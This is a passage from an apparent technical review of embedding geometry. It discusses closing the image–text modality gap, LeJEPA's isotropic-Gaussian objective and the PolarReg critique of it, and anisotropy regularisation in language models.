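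The construction guarantees that accuracy doesn't change, but it can't reduce the gap when the captions vary in every direction, as more than 512 varied captions usually do in a 512-dimensional space. Chowers and colleagues offer a version that ignores directions with little variance, which closes more of the gap but can change some rankings.

They found similar gains when they rounded the embeddings to save storage. But the rounding was unusually coarse because they divided the range from −3 to 3 into equal steps, while a typical coordinate of a unit vector in 512 dimensions is only about 0.04. A grid fitted to the embeddings would cause smaller errors and leave less to correct.

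Rephrasing is a more realistic test, because replacing the standard wording around a class name can lower such models' accuracy by more than six points. The proof does not cover rephrasing, because rephrasing shifts embeddings mostly in the directions where captions already vary. Closing the gap still improved accuracy on rephrased answers to questions about images. This suggests that the benefit extends beyond the cases the proof covers, though the reason is unclear.

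### Medical images and text

Restrepo and colleagues closed the gap between image and text embeddings by varying amounts in the four models and eight datasets whose cones they had measured. They moved the mean image and text embeddings towards each other, rescaled the embeddings, joined each image embedding to its text embedding, and trained a linear classifier on the result. Closing part of the gap consistently improved the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On medical data, general models gained more than medical models. Closing the gap completely was sometimes slightly worse than closing part of it, mainly for medical models on retinal images.

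Their procedure loses no information specific to images or text, although they attribute these declines to such a loss. It moves each point on the unit sphere by a fixed vector shorter than 1 and projects it back onto the sphere, so one can recover the original point exactly.

A linear classifier's bias could also absorb a plain shift in the embeddings, so the gains must come from the rescaling or from easier training. In a strong cone, embeddings differ only slightly, and a classifier trained with a small, fixed learning rate may stop before it makes full use of those differences. Removing part of the mean and rescaling enlarges the differences. If this explains the gains, training the classifier for longer or standardising its inputs should achieve much of the same improvement.

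### Is an even spread a good aim?

LeJEPA, a training method introduced by Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun in 2025, aims for embeddings with an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. Such embeddings have neither a cone nor dimensional collapse. The argument for this aim is that the later task is unknown during pre-training, and a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights will underuse directions with little variance. In ridge regression, for example, the penalty α shrinks the weight for a direction with variance λ by the factor λ/(λ + α). With α = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. Equal variances protect against the worst case, a task that depends on the weakest direction.

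Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, reply that real tasks are not worst cases. They also found that LeJEPA does not produce the isotropic features it is designed to produce. Its regulariser projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and checks whether each projection looks Gaussian. With 64-dimensional embeddings and batches of 256, the check accepted 90% of batches constructed to use only 32 dimensions. Adding more random directions did not help, although larger batches did. In a network trained this way, the participation ratio was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200, against a target of 64.

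Their case against the aim itself concerns the lengths of embeddings. In an isotropic Gaussian, length and direction are independent. But LeJEPA also pulls together the views of each image, and this part of its loss is proportional to

Σᵢ ρᵢ² Dᵢ

where ρᵢ is the length of image i's embeddings and Dᵢ measures how much the directions of its views disagree. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.5, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. Giving the ambiguous image the shorter length makes the sum 0.9, while the opposite choice makes it 2.1. Training therefore gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings, which breaks the independence.

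Das and Chaudhari's alternative, PolarReg, keeps the Gaussian's distribution of lengths and its even spread of directions but lets the two depend on each other. An early version reached 81.0% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 80.0% when they also enforced independence and 78.9% for LeJEPA's regulariser. On the full ImageNet, the final version reached 78.8% with a large vision transformer, 1.8 points more than a recent variant of LeJEPA trained for just as long.

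The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. PolarReg still pushes directions towards an even spread, and its early version had a higher participation ratio than LeJEPA's regulariser, between 49 and 53 from epoch 40 onwards. These experiments therefore support avoiding both cones and collapse. They are evidence against making length independent of direction, but this issue does not arise for SimCLR or CLIP, whose losses use embeddings of length 1.

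Evidence from language models more directly challenges the idea that even spread is better. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, William Rudman and Carsten Eickhoff added a term to the training loss that could raise or lower IsoScore*, their measure of how evenly variance is distributed. Lowering it improved performance on most of the tasks and models they tried. Because IsoScore* doesn't depend on the mean, this result concerns the spectrum and doesn't show whether a cone is harmful.

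Rudman and Eickhoff's result also need not conflict with Parupudi's finding that dominant directions hurt. Rudman and Eickhoff trained their models for each task, so the output layer could learn how much weight to give every direction. Parupudi compared finished embeddings by cosine similarity, which has no learned weights, so the directions with the largest values dominate.
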